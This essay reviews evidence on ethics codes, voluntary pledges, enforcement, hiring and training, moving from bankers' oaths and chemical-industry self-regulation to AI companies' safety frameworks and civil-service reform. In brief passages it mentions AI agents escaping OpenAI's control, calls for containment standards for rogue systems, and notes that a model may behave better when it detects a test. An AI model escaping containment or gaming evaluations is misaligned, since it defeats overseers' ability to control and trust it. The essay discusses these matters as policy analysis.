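Weitzel and Kirchler (2023), in *The Banker's oath and financial advice*, sent professional auditors to 201 Dutch financial advisers. According to their 2021 slides on the study, *The Banker's Oath And Financial Advice*, each auditor posed as a customer who wanted to buy a car and had €12,000 in savings. The customer could buy the car and still keep the recommended €3,800 for emergencies. Loans cost more than savings earned, so an honest adviser would have told the customer to use the savings, but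 the bank would have earned more from a loan.

Some auditors first asked the adviser about the bankers' oath, while others asked about its central idea without mentioning the oath. Advisers were less likely to put the bank's interests first when asked about the oath itself. But the effect was smaller than Dutch regulators had predicted, according to an earlier version of the paper by Weitzel and Kirchler (2021).

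This is better evidence than a questionnaire, because the advisers thought they were dealing with real customers. However, every adviser had already sworn the oath, so the study measured the effect of being reminded of it, not of swearing it. The study also cannot distinguish conscience from fear, because an adviser whose customer mentions the oath may remember her promise or may suspect that the customer knows how to complain. AI researchers would rarely get such a reminder, since the people whom a dangerous model might harm are not present when somebody decides to release it.

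### Impact statements at NeurIPS

In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, required every paper to include a statement of its "broader impact", covering ethical questions and possible harm to society. Authors could write that the requirement did not apply to their work. Reviewers could refer troubling papers to ethics specialists, and the organisers rejected four of more than 9,000 submissions on ethical grounds.

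Priyanka Nanayakkara, Jessica Hullman and Nicholas Diakopoulos (2021) analysed a sample of 300 statements. The statements discussed bias, privacy, jobs and the environment, but varied greatly in how specific they were and whether they proposed any remedy. Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues (2022) compiled the statements from all of the roughly 1,900 accepted papers and found that authors' willingness to discuss harms as well as benefits varied with their field and the kind of institution they worked for. Both teams studied what researchers wrote, so they could not tell whether anyone had changed or dropped a project after thinking about its consequences.

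The conference dropped the compulsory statement after a year. Since 2021 authors have instead filled in a checklist, with one question on whether the paper discusses possible negative effects on society. They may answer yes, no or not applicable, and give a reason. The organisers can reject a paper without review if the checklist is missing, but not merely for an honest "no". Authors therefore have a strong incentive to complete the checklist, but only a weak incentive to think hard about their answers.

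The trial had some success. Thousands of researchers who had never written about the harm their work might do had to write at least a paragraph, and ethics reviewers now have an established place at the conference. But researchers faced the requirement only when they had already done the work and wanted to publish it. The requirement also applied only to submitted work, so a company could avoid it by keeping its research private.

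Published principles seem to have affected developers outside the conference circuit even less. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (Corrêa, De Oliveira and Massmann, 2022) describes interviews at three Finnish healthcare start-ups. Earlier researchers had chosen these start-ups because they expected ethics to matter more there. The developers sometimes worried about ethical issues but had no clear way of dealing with them. One answer about responsibility was "our responsibility is to keep the project on schedule".

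### The chemical industry's promise

In December 1984 gas leaked from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. American chemical companies feared strict new laws. In 1988 their trade association adopted Responsible Care, a programme first developed in Canada, and made it a condition of membership. Members promised to follow codes on matters including pollution, accident prevention and transport. For the programme's first decade, the association relied mainly on members' own reports of their progress and did not use outside inspectors to check them.

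Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) tested whether Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, had reduced pollution. They used federal records of toxic releases from about 3,600 plants between 1987 and 1996, weighted each chemical by how poisonous it was, and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. After joining, members reduced their pollution no faster than non-members, and by some measures more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties.

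One would expect this if outsiders can see who belongs to a programme but not who follows its rules. A dirty company gains the most from membership, because its own reputation is worse than the group's, but cleaning up would also cost it the most. Without inspections it can join and skip the expense, which gives careful members less reason to follow the rules.

Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) estimated that joining Responsible Care raised a plant's toxic pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. But in a separate study, they found that the programme reduced accidents by roughly two-thirds. This is probably because an explosion kills a company's own workers and wrecks its plant, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. Companies may keep a promise without outside enforcement if it helps them do something they already have reason to do.

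AI companies' pledges probably divide in the same way. A company that promises to protect its models from theft is protecting its most valuable property, and customers will notice if it breaks a promise about their data. A promise to stop training until a model is safe is much more like a promise about pollution, because the company bears the cost and other people get most of the benefit.

### The pause pledge and the White House accord

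Anthropic made that kind of promise in September 2023. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set rules for handling dangerous capabilities, the company committed to pause training if its models became more capable than its safety measures could manage. Supporters hoped that other companies would copy the policy and that governments would then make it law. Several companies published similar frameworks, but with weaker commitments to stop.

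In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and removed the pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies instead on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. OpenAI had already said in its 2025 Preparedness Framework that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

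Anthropic's change is strong evidence for the sceptics because the company had made safety central to its reputation and employed many people who cared about the pledge. It had a reasonable argument that a company that pauses while its rivals continue may lose its influence without making anyone safer. But this was equally true in 2023, and a promise that lapses when competitors get close gives the public no protection in the situation it was meant for. Outside enforcement would change a company's incentives because it could bind its rivals too.

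Companies sometimes pause voluntarily, as OpenAI did after its agents escaped. Its pauses show that a frontier company can tolerate losing a few weeks, but they don't show that it would accept a year-long pause. OpenAI also decided for itself when to resume.

The law has begun to give such frameworks limited force. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and lets the state seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow the framework. However, a company can avoid a penalty by removing a commitment from its framework before acting against it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within thirty days.

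The largest recent pledge is voluntary and has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to CNA. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord at the White House on 29 September 2026. They agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee on safety, the Associated Press and Forbes reported. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit.

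The accord could still be useful if the auditors are independent and publish their findings, because customers, insurers and staff could then act on them. Responsible Care, by contrast, lacked external auditors in its early years. But the accord's signatories made few commitments they could not reverse. A company that disliked its auditor's conclusions could replace the auditor or leave the accord, and nobody could fine it for doing so.

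### The scientists' letter

Two weeks later, on 13 October, around 400 scientists from 34 countries argued in an open letter that voluntary commitments were not enough. The signatories included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of modern AI. CNA reports that they called for an international body to set containment standards for AI systems with advanced hacking abilities. The body would also keep a register of serious security incidents, which the scientists want to make public eventually.

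In their letter, the scientists proposed that companies at first keep frontier models physically cut off from outside networks and put them under independent oversight. These demands are more precise than most statements of principle, and an inspector could check them. But the scientists also asked companies to adopt strict containment immediately, while governments worked on a formal system, so for now they depend on voluntary action, which they consider inadequate.

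Not everyone agreed that a new body was necessary. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, had said a few days earlier that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He has argued that the recent incidents mostly reflect engineering failures rather than a threat to humanity's existence. But containment standards are a normal response to engineering failures, so his argument challenges the signatories' fears more than their proposal.

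The history of the lie detector supports the signatories' belief that expert opinion needs legal backing. In the 1920s an American court refused to admit polygraph results because scientists did not generally accept the method. Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* recounts how scientific doubts helped to keep the polygraph largely out of criminal trials while employers went on using it freely. In 1983 a congressional research office found little evidence that the test was valid, and found that people outside the federal government were still giving more than a million tests a year for hiring. Scientists doubted the test in both settings, but only the courts had a rule that gave scientists' opinion weight. In 1988 Congress banned most private employers from using the test.

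### Why outside rules also need willing people

The usual reply to the sceptics is that laws depend on people to enforce them. Inspectors must want to find problems, employees must tell them the truth, and politicians must let them work. On 11 October the Trump administration lifted a block on American companies giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models for safety testing. The companies had been willing to work with an outside evaluator, but a government had stopped them. Proposals to replace researchers' promises with government oversight therefore have to account for governments that don't want to provide it.

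Volkswagen shows how people can obey a rule in form while defeating its purpose. Emissions limits were law in Europe and the United States, with official tests and heavy penalties. The company's software detected when a car was being tested and reduced its emissions until the test ended. According to McNamara and colleagues, software engineers objected to management but did not go to the authorities. The scheme lasted for years, until outside researchers measured the cars' emissions on the road. It cost Volkswagen some $30 billion, and researchers attributed an estimated 59 early deaths in the United States to the extra pollution.

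Sceptics are right that the law eventually punished Volkswagen, which no code of ethics would have done. But if one of those engineers had gone to a regulator, the fraud might have ended much sooner. AI tests may be even easier to defeat. A company could train its model on questions like those in an official test, and the model may behave better when it detects a test. A regulator would probably first learn of either problem from a researcher inside the company who felt a duty to report it.

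More rules don't reliably produce better conduct either. *Innovation and Effectiveness of Ethics Policies in Central Public Administrations in Europe* (Demmke and Le Bihan, 2025) surveyed the administrations of 26 countries and the EU institutions. It found that countries with highly detailed regulations did no better or worse than those that emphasised values, and that some countries without a full system of ethics management might still perform well. This is weak evidence against enforcement, though, because many administrations had little data on whether they enforced their rules.

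Enforcement and conscience may strengthen each other. *Good apples in good barrels* reports that conscientious people respond more than others to the enforcement of a code, which counts against treating penalties as a substitute for good character. The finding suggests that an AI company would get more from an enforced code if it also hired conscientious researchers, and perhaps if it trained them well.

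Mittelstadt objected to principles on their own, so his argument leaves room for codes backed by outside enforcement. He thought it unacceptable that the public should have to rely on developers' personal convictions. Codes have mattered most where somebody could punish people for ignoring them. In American medicine and at INPO, practitioners supplied much of the content of the rules, and the state supplied the threat of punishment. This historical evidence can't show exactly how much each contributed, but it fits the research on workplace codes.

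### A code for alignment research

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, July 2026) sets out a code of eight principles for researchers who claim that an AI system is safe. The code would give enforcers something more definite to check than general principles. Keivan Navaie, of Lancaster University, argues that ordinary AI research rewards good average performance, whereas safety research has to rule out rare disasters. A model that passes 99.9% of its tests may look excellent on a leaderboard, but safety researchers need to know what happened in the other 0.1%.

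Under Navaie's code, researchers would report their worst results as well as their average, state what they remain unsure about, and have someone independent check their main claim. In a pilot, he read ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their own limitations, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. He assessed the papers alone, and with such a small sample, the true share of papers with independent checks could be as high as 28%. A larger study with a second assessor is under way.

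Navaie expects the first researchers to adopt the code to be at a disadvantage because they would spend longer on each paper than their competitors. He therefore wants conferences, funders and laboratories to score papers against it. A conference that rejected low-scoring papers would enforce more than NeurIPS does with its checklist, and a funder could go further by withholding money. Neither could do much about a company that funds its own research and doesn't publish it. But Navaie has matched his principles to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, so a regulator could ask for the same evidence from a company that wants to sell a model in Europe.

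## Whether integrity comes from recruitment, training or leadership

An enforced code works best on people who already want to follow it, so reformers need to know where people get their standards. AI companies should change whom they hire if researchers arrive with their standards already formed. But if researchers learn their standards at work, careful hiring will achieve little, because new recruits will soon pick up the habits of a careless team. Most of the evidence concerns students, officials, bankers and doctors, and much of it relies on a method for measuring dishonesty in people who have reason to hide it.

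### Measuring dishonesty with dice

Barfort, Harmon and colleagues (2019), in *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service*, asked students in Copenhagen to play an online guessing game. A player thinks of a number from one to six and keeps it to herself. The computer rolls a die and then asks which number she had in mind. If she reports a match, she wins about 33 US cents. Nobody can prove that she lied, but an honest player guesses right only one time in six on average.

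Suppose 100 people play 40 rounds each and report 2,000 correct guesses out of 4,000. If they were all honest, they would get about 667 right, and luck would rarely shift that total by more than 50. Let *c* be the cheating rate, meaning the share of rounds in which people claim a win whatever number they had in mind. They win one in six of the remaining rounds, so the share of reported wins is *c* + (1 − *c*)/6. Setting this equal to one half gives *c* = 0.4. At that rate, people claim 1,600 wins by cheating and win 400 of the 2,400 rounds they play honestly, for a total of 2,000.

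Roughly 1,333 of those 2,000 wins are false, since a cheat would have guessed right one time in six anyway, but no one can tell which ones. The method also gives little evidence about any one player. Someone who reports ten correct guesses out of 40 may be lying, but about 12% of honest players would get ten or more right. In Copenhagen, 73% of the students reported ten or more.

In *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, Hanna and Wang (2017) tested whether lying for small rewards is related to conduct at work. They studied 165 government nurses in the Indian state of Karnataka. Inspectors had recorded the nurses' attendance on surprise visits. Each nurse rolled a die in private and won more sweets for reporting higher numbers (the researchers could not pay officials in cash). Nurses who reported above-average totals were 7.5 percentage points more likely to be absent when an inspector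 visited. This evidence is suggestive rather than strong, because when Hanna and Wang used the nurses' exact scores, the link met only a looser standard of statistical significance than researchers usually require.

### Who wants the job

The same two studies used dice to test whether honest people choose public service, and their results were opposite. In Bangalore, India, Hanna and Wang had 669 final-year students each roll a die 42 times in private and paid them more for reporting higher numbers. About a third reported totals that an honest player would reach less than 1% of the time. Students with above-average totals were 6.3 percentage points more likely to want a government job. Students who kept more money for themselves when they could share some with a charity were also more likely to want one.

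In a study of 862 law, economics and political science students in Denmark, those who ranked public administration among their top two careers cheated 36% of the time, compared with 46% for the others.

Pay explains part of the difference. Danish graduates in these subjects start on about $830 a month more in the private sector. Students who put pay among the two most important features of a job cheated more and were much less likely to want public service, so many of the less honest ones went to banks and law firms. Barfort and colleagues asked the students to choose between the two sectors at different wages. As the government wage rose, the group choosing government work became less honest on average, and once the government paid about $1,700 a month more than private employers, that group was less honest than the one choosing private work. In many poorer countries the government does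 pay more than private employers. Indian officials also have more chances to take bribes, which makes the job more attractive to people who would take them.

This explanation is plausible, but neither study could test the part about bribes, because neither could change how corrupt a government was. Russia doesn't fit the explanation well. Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Tepe and colleagues (2026), in *Public sector culture does not increase honest behavior*, note that Russian students who wanted government jobs were more honest than their classmates, as in Denmark, although Russia is far more corrupt. A field study of 40 countries, *Public sector honesty and corruption*, found no general difference in honesty between public and private employees, and no evidence that selection explains how honest officials are.

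Favourable selection doesn't keep everyone honest either. Since 2015, Danish courts have convicted more than ten officials of taking gifts from the IT company Atea, and most of the accused worked in places dominated by graduates of the same three subjects.

An employer can still influence who applies. Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2020), in *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent*, tested this in Zambia, where the government was hiring health workers for remote villages. Officials wanted capable recruits but worried that ambitious ones would care less about the villagers. Recruitment posters advertised career advancement, including promotion to nurse or clinical officer, in half of 48 districts, and the chance to serve the community in the other half. The recruits then all trained together for a year and heard the same information about promotion, so any later difference between the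 two groups' work should have come from who had applied.

The career posters attracted applicants who were abler on average but, as officials had feared, less keen to help others. However, the hiring panels mostly chose the ablest applicants, and among these, the ones from the career districts were as keen to help as the ones from the other districts. Ashraf and colleagues' explanation is that someone with better-paid options will apply for a modest village job only if she also cares about the work. The recruits from the career districts made 29% more household visits and held twice as many community meetings, and the share of underweight young children was 25% lower where they worked.

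The trial measured helpfulness and effort, not honesty. Its result also depended on panels that could recognise talent, since a government that picked applicants at random from the career districts would have hired people who were less public-spirited. The promised careers developed slowly, and by 2019 only five of the original 307 health workers had applied for the further training they needed for promotion.

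### What people pick up at work

In 2014 the economists Alain Cohn, Ernst Fehr and Michel André Maréchal published an experiment with 128 employees of a large international bank. Some first answered questions about their jobs, and the rest about their leisure time. Everyone then tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results, with up to $20 at stake on each toss. Those asked about leisure reported winning 51.6% of the time, and those asked about work 58.2%. Honest players win half their tosses on average, so the cheating rate is twice the excess over 50%, or about 3% in the leisure group and 16% in the work group. Questions about their jobs did not make people in other industries cheat more, and the economists blamed the culture of banking.

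Zoe Rahwan, Erez Yoeli and Barbara Fasolo repeated the experiment with bankers in the Middle East and the Asia-Pacific region, and reported in 2019 that the reminder had no significant effect. Most of the banks they approached had refused to take part. Cohn and his colleagues replied that banks willing to let outsiders test their staff may have the healthiest cultures. Both sides could be right, in which case the culture at one bank is a poor guide to the culture at another.

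Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues tested similar reminders on 2,827 public employees in five countries. In Germany, Israel, Sweden and Italy, the researchers detected no difference in cheating between employees who had just described their public sector work and those who had described their home town and hobbies. On average, people claimed about six correct guesses out of twelve, when honest players would have made two. Across the four countries together, however, the reminder strengthened employees' stated wish to serve the public. In Britain, employees played in pairs and earned money only when both reported the same number. The reminder again strengthened their stated wish to serve the public. It also led them to report higher numbers, which paid more, but it did not lead to more matches. This is weak evidence that the reminder made them cheat more.

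These results should worry any company that judges its culture by what staff say about the mission. They are less informative about how people learn habits at work, because answering a few questions before a game is a poor substitute for spending years among colleagues. Edika Quispe-Torreblanca and Neil Stewart (2019) studied around 35,000 officers and staff of London's Metropolitan Police, using moves between groups to separate the influence of colleagues from the tendency of similar people to work together. When misconduct among a person's colleagues was 10% higher, that person's own later misconduct rose by about 8%. The figures cover only recorded misconduct, but they are much better evidence for socialisation than a coin-tossing game because they concern real offences at work.

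Medical teachers call this kind of learning the hidden curriculum. Frederic Hafferty and Ronald Franks used the idea in 1994 to argue that students learn most of their ethics on the wards and in the corridors, regardless of what they are taught in ethics courses. For example, a student who has been taught to respect patients may still laugh when a senior doctor jokes about one, because the student needs a good report from that doctor.

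A survey from the same year by Chris Feudtner, Dimitri Christakis and Nicholas Christakis shows how common such lessons were at six medical schools in Pennsylvania. Of the 665 students who replied, almost all had heard doctors insult patients, 61% had seen colleagues do something they thought unethical, and 62% felt that they had lost some of their own principles. Students who had witnessed misconduct were more likely to have acted improperly themselves for fear of a bad evaluation. Only about a third of the students surveyed replied, and those with a grievance may have been more likely to reply.

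Some doctors, though, show signs of trouble before they have had much time to learn bad conduct from others. Maxine Papadakis and colleagues (2005) compared 235 doctors whom American state medical boards had disciplined with 469 undisciplined classmates. Teachers had noted unprofessional behaviour in the student files of 39% of the disciplined doctors and 19% of the others. The strongest predictor of discipline was severe irresponsibility, such as repeatedly failing to turn up or to follow up on patients' care. Poor grades also predicted discipline, but less well.

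This is good evidence that conduct persists, but licensing boards that used such records to keep people out would make many mistakes. If one doctor in a hundred eventually faced discipline, the same percentages would mean that only about 2% of students with a bad note in their files ever did. Medical schools would do better to supervise these students closely than to expel them.

### Ethics courses

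Formal training is the remedy organisations use most often, perhaps because it's easy to buy. Logan Watts and colleagues (2017) pooled 66 studies of ethics teaching in the sciences, covering about 10,000 people, and found that courses raised scores by roughly half a standard deviation, enough to move an average student ahead of about two-thirds of those who had not taken the course. An earlier review of 25 business ethics programmes, by Ethan Waples and colleagues (2009), found a minimal benefit.

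Most of these studies tested what people knew or how they reasoned, often soon after the course. A researcher can get better at analysing a dilemma without acting differently when asked to sign off a model. U4's *The effectiveness of integrity led anti-corruption interventions*, a review from an anti-corruption centre in Norway, found little evidence on behaviour. Employers tend to record attendance and ask whether participants enjoyed the training. In one Hungarian programme for officials, participants were very satisfied but learned almost nothing. Comparing organisations that train their staff with those that don't is no better a test, since, as U4 points out, an organisation may hold the training because it already cares about ethics.

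A trial in Ghana was more encouraging. In *Proud to Belong*, Donna Harris and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned traffic police officers to a course that encouraged them to see themselves as agents of change in the force. More than a year later, those who had attended cheated less in a game played for money. This suggests that training can work when it changes how people see their job and not just what they know about the rules, though this was only one programme and officers may behave differently on the road than in a game.

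### What leaders change

Honest teams may choose honest leaders, so a correlation between the two is weak evidence that leaders influence their teams. Giovanna d'Adda and colleagues (2017), in *Do Leaders Affect Ethical Conduct?*, avoided this problem by setting up small firms in a laboratory and choosing the leaders at random. The firms competed, and members could increase their firm's earnings by cheating. Leaders could make a statement to the group and decide how to share out the rewards, and both the statements and the sharing affected how much their followers cheated. The experiment lasted an afternoon at most and involved strangers, so if anything it probably understates the influence of a boss who controls somebody's promotion.

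A leader's example can also influence people who have never met him. Nicolás Ajzenman (2021) studied Mexican towns where official audits had exposed corruption by the local government. After the news came out, cheating in tests rose among the towns' secondary school pupils and stayed higher for over a year.

Field evidence from inside public agencies is weaker. Shahidul Hassan, Bradley Wright and Gary Yukl (2014) surveyed people who worked under 161 managers in an American state government. Staff who rated their manager as more ethical took less time off and were more willing to report ethical problems. The researchers allowed for how fair and supportive the managers were, but people who like their boss may give favourable answers to every question. Data on how many problems staff actually reported, and what happened to them afterwards, would also be more useful than their stated willingness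 to report.

Leaders matter most where misconduct has become normal. The OECD's *Behavioural Insights for Public Integrity* gives the example of an office where nearly everyone inflates their travel expenses. An honest claim would cost an employee money and might expose her colleagues, so appeals to her conscience will have little effect. The OECD suggests that such a group may need outside help or a complete change of leadership. The same handbook relies heavily on older psychology experiments, including one in which mentioning an honour code reduced cheating. When 25 laboratories repeated a companion experiment, in which recalling the Ten Commandments had reduced cheating, they found no such effect.

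Overall, colleagues and bosses seem to influence conduct more than courses do, and the evidence for their influence is more consistent than the evidence for selection. This supports reforming how AI companies work over relying on an entrance examination. Hiring still matters, because recruits become the colleagues, and later the bosses, who influence others.

### What is known about AI companies

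Nobody has published a measurement of how recruitment, training or leadership affects integrity at a frontier AI company. No study compares the honesty of people who apply to Anthropic, OpenAI or Meta with that of other computer scientists, and none follows recruits to see whether their standards change. The available evidence consists of recruiting claims, pay and staff movements, and can be interpreted in several ways.

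Anthropic and OpenAI both recruit with mission statements about making advanced AI safe or beneficial. The investment firm SignalFire reported in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. It found that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Anthropic's mission may explain these figures, but so may the rapid rise in the value of its shares. Far more people at Anthropic than at Meta signed the July 2026 statement on pacing AI, but this could reflect whom Anthropic hires, what people learn there, or the fact that its chief executive signed too.

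High pay makes it harder for a laboratory to select researchers who care about its mission. Suppose a researcher could earn $2 million a year elsewhere. If a safety-minded laboratory offers her $500,000, she will join only if the mission is worth at least $1.5 million a year to her. If it offers $2 million, she could join without losing money even if she cared nothing for the mission. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee by the end of 2025. The Danish results suggest that money on this scale will attract some people with weaker scruples, although Copenhagen students choosing between a ministry and a bank are only a rough guide to researchers choosing between two AI companies.

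Interviewers could try to filter applicants instead, but applicants know what interviewers want to hear. When Hanna and Wang asked the Indian nurses directly for their views on bribery and success, the answers did not predict who would be absent from work. An AI company would probably learn more from a candidate's former colleagues, especially about whether she had ever raised an unwelcome problem.

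Equity also affects people after they join. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of their shares to investors. Someone who holds a large stake and expects another sale next year has a personal reason to hope that a worrying test result is a false alarm, and may give it too little weight without being dishonest. No one has measured how much equity changes such judgements in the AI industry.

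Even successful hiring for mission may not produce safety norms. A recruit may be devoted to preventing an AI disaster and believe that the best way to prevent one is for her company to win the race. According to the OECD, people excuse misconduct more easily when it also benefits someone else, and a researcher who thinks she is protecting humanity may believe that everyone benefits. The British employees who reported higher dice rolls after thinking about public service are limited evidence of the same risk.

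Rapid growth makes workplace culture harder to control. OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023 and around 4,000 two years later, so at least four in five had joined in between. Newcomers then learn largely from other newcomers, who bring habits from previous jobs, and this could dilute the existing culture, whether good or bad.

AI companies could find out much more at little cost. They could vary the wording of job advertisements at random, as Zambia did, and compare how the recruits behave a few years later. They could also plant a known fault in a model shortly before a launch review, without telling the team, and record who notices it, who reports it and how their manager responds. This would be a better test than dice games, which would be of little use because many AI researchers would recognise the trick. An outside evaluator should run the test and publish the results, because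 a company that did badly would have a strong incentive to withhold them.

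## How civil services were reformed in British India, Britain and the United States

The history of civil services covers decades, whereas dice games and recruitment trials follow people for a few years at most. In British India, Britain and the United States, reformers took over services whose officials largely served themselves or their patrons, and left behind services whose officials seldom took bribes or owed their jobs to a politician. All three services moved from patronage (hiring and promotion through personal or political connection) to merit recruitment (hiring by examination or assessed competence). But the reformers also changed pay, job security and supervision, often well before they introduced examinations, so the examinations may not account for most of the improvement.

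### The East India Company's merchants

The first case began in the East India Company, a London trading firm whose army, under Robert Clive, defeated the ruler of Bengal in 1757. Eight years later the Company gained the right to collect the taxes of Bengal and neighbouring provinces. Its officials still behaved as merchants. A junior clerk earned about £5 a year plus allowances, and the Company let its staff supplement their pay by trading within Asia on their own account. After 1757, with the Company now the military power in Bengal, they claimed exemption from local customs duties and so undercut Indian merchants who had to pay them. They also took presents from princes who wanted to gain or keep a throne. A House of Commons committee later counted more than £2 million in presents between 1757 and 1765, including £234,000 that Clive received after his victory.

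Simply banning presents did little. In 1765 the directors made their staff sign promises to refuse them, but left salaries low and private trade profitable. Parliament was able to intervene in 1773, when the Company was close to bankruptcy and needed a government loan of £1.4 million. The Regulating Act of that year banned presents, barred the most senior officials from private trade and paid the governor-general £25,000 a year. An act in 1784 put the Company's political decisions under ministers' supervision.

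Lord Cornwallis, who arrived as governor-general in 1786, found that the abuses had continued among more junior officials. He told the directors that their representative at Benares had a salary of 1,000 rupees a month but made nearly 400,000 rupees a year, more than thirty times his official pay. Cornwallis required officials who collected taxes or judged cases to give up private business, and in return the Company paid them properly. A tax collector received 1,500 rupees a month, or roughly £1,800 a year, plus a commission on the revenue. Anyone who wanted to remain a merchant could join a separate commercial branch, where he had no power to tax or judge.

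By the early nineteenth century the senior service had a good reputation for financial honesty, though nobody measured the change and many of the people who praised the service were members. A comparison with Indian officials suggests that pay mattered. Cornwallis thought Indians were corrupt by nature and shut them out of the senior posts. They went on doing most of the everyday work for small salaries, and complaints that they took bribes continued for decades, although the rules forbade everyone to take them. The comparison is crude, because British officials judged their Indian subordinates with prejudice, and because the Indians had no prospect of promotion to give them another reason to stay honest.

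In 1806 the Company opened a college for its recruits, which soon moved to Haileybury in Hertfordshire. Boys of about sixteen spent two years there studying law, history, Indian languages and political economy, which Thomas Malthus taught. They then worked alongside their old classmates for most of their lives, so an official who took a bribe risked disgrace among people he had known since school. The directors still chose who went, and in 1809 a parliamentary committee found that brokers had been selling nominations.

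Parliament took the nominations away from the directors in 1853. A committee under the historian Thomas Macaulay designed an open examination, which candidates first sat in 1855, and the college closed in 1858. Open competition may have produced abler officials, but it arrived some sixty years after Cornwallis had left Bengal, so it can't be why earlier officials had stopped taking presents.

### Britain's slow move to open competition

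Charles Trevelyan, the senior official at the Treasury in the 1850s and Macaulay's brother-in-law, had trained at Haileybury and started his career in India. William Gladstone, then chancellor of the exchequer, asked him and the Conservative politician Stafford Northcote to propose a reform of the civil service in Britain, where the main complaint was incompetence rather than plunder. Patrons placed relatives and supporters in government offices, including some who had failed at other careers. Sir William Hayter, who managed the Treasury's patronage, rigged the contests that did exist by keeping two hopeless candidates to compete against whomever he wanted to appoint (Southam, 2022, *Northcote-Trevelyan and the journey to a 'permanent, professional and impartial civil service'*).

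The Northcote-Trevelyan report of 1854 recommended open examinations and promotion on merit. A year later the government set up a Civil Service Commission to test recruits, but patrons still chose most of the people who took the tests. From 1859 officials could not draw a pension without the commission's certificate, which gave departments a reason to take the tests seriously. Even so, only 28 of the 9,826 certificates the commission issued between 1855 and 1868 went to people who had won a fully open competition. In June 1870 Robert Lowe, the chancellor, made open competition the normal method of recruitment with an Order in Council, a decree that needed no vote in Parliament. The order did not at first apply to the Foreign Office or the Home Office.

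Written rules of conduct came much later. In 1928, after some Foreign Office officials had speculated in foreign currency, an inquiry described the civil service as a profession with an unwritten code. Southam quotes its view that "the most effective sanction lies in the public opinion of the service itself". This is close to the definition of a professional norm, and officials had no general handbook to consult. The norm came under strain in the 1980s, when a defence official, Clive Ponting, leaked papers about the sinking of an Argentine warship, and in the 1990s, when two members of Parliament were caught in a scandal over taking cash to ask parliamentary questions. A civil service code naming integrity, honesty, objectivity and impartiality followed in 1996, and a statute in 2010. The code gave officials a right to report unlawful orders to the commission. The British service fits Wilensky's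 usual sequence well, since he found that an occupation usually writes its code of ethics last.

The examinations probably get too much credit for the honesty of British officials. From the 1780s onwards, Parliament abolished many sinecures (paid posts with no duties) and replaced officials' fees with salaries. In 1866 it created an independent auditor to check departments' accounts. Holding office had therefore become much less lucrative before most officials had to pass an open examination.

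### How the United States gave up the spoils system

American officials could expect to lose their jobs when their party lost the presidency. Under the spoils system, the winners gave government posts to their supporters, who had to campaign for the party and give it part of their salaries. The results were often poor. *Strengthening State Capacity* (Aneja and Xu, 2023) mentions a new postmaster in New York who found bags of undelivered mail scattered around the building. At the New York customs house, which collected a large share of federal revenue, investigators in 1877 found clerks with no duties and weighers who copied the weights off the packages. *Civil Service Exams and Organizational Performance* (Moreira and Pérez, 2021) reports that the investigators blamed fraud and error for losses of up to 40% of revenue.

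Reformers had been campaigning since the 1860s, with little success. In July 1881 Charles Guiteau shot the new president, James Garfield, who he believed owed him a post. Garfield died in September, and his murder gave reformers an example everyone could understand. After the Democrats won the House of Representatives in 1882, Republicans feared they would lose the presidency too, and supported a merit system as a way to keep their own appointees in office. In January 1883 the Pendleton Act was signed by President Chester Arthur, who had run the New York customs house until President Hayes removed him in 1878.

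The act made applicants for certain posts sit competitive examinations, which examiners marked without knowing the candidates' names. Managers had to choose from the top four scorers. The act also set up a bipartisan commission to supervise hiring and stopped parties from demanding a share of officials' pay. At first it covered only about 10% of federal employees, but it let presidents add more. Benjamin Harrison added 556 more post offices in January 1893, two months after losing his bid for re-election. Other presidents did the same, and any president leaving office had an obvious motive to protect people his party had appointed. By 1921 the merit system covered 80% of the federal civilian workforce.

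### What economists have measured

Because the act was extended gradually, researchers can compare places that had the reform with places that did not. In 1883 it applied to post offices with at least 50 staff, which were in 23 cities. Aneja and Xu digitised records for 2,319 cities and looked at how delivery errors changed in each group. If errors fell by 10% in the unreformed cities and by 26% in the reformed ones, the fall attributed to the reform would be about 18%, the part that the general trend can't account for. Their actual estimates were 15–20%. In the cities with home delivery, each carrier also handled 8–10% more mail.

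These results are fairly convincing. Clerks on the mail trains recorded the errors, so a postmaster could not improve his figures by hiding mistakes. Before the reform, errors had followed similar trends in the bigger cities, where it began, and in the others, which makes it less likely that the bigger cities were improving faster anyway. The drop in errors after 1883 was also similar to the drop after 1893.

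Better recruits do not seem to explain the improvement. Five years after the rules took effect, people appointed through patronage still filled half the jobs in the average reformed post office. The new recruits were much like the old ones in literacy, age and birthplace, though these are rough guides to ability. The reform reduced turnover among clerks and carriers around presidential elections, and errors fell most in election years. In the American Economic Association's *Building better bureaucracy* (2024), Xu says that he and Aneja initially expected the examinations to be the cause.

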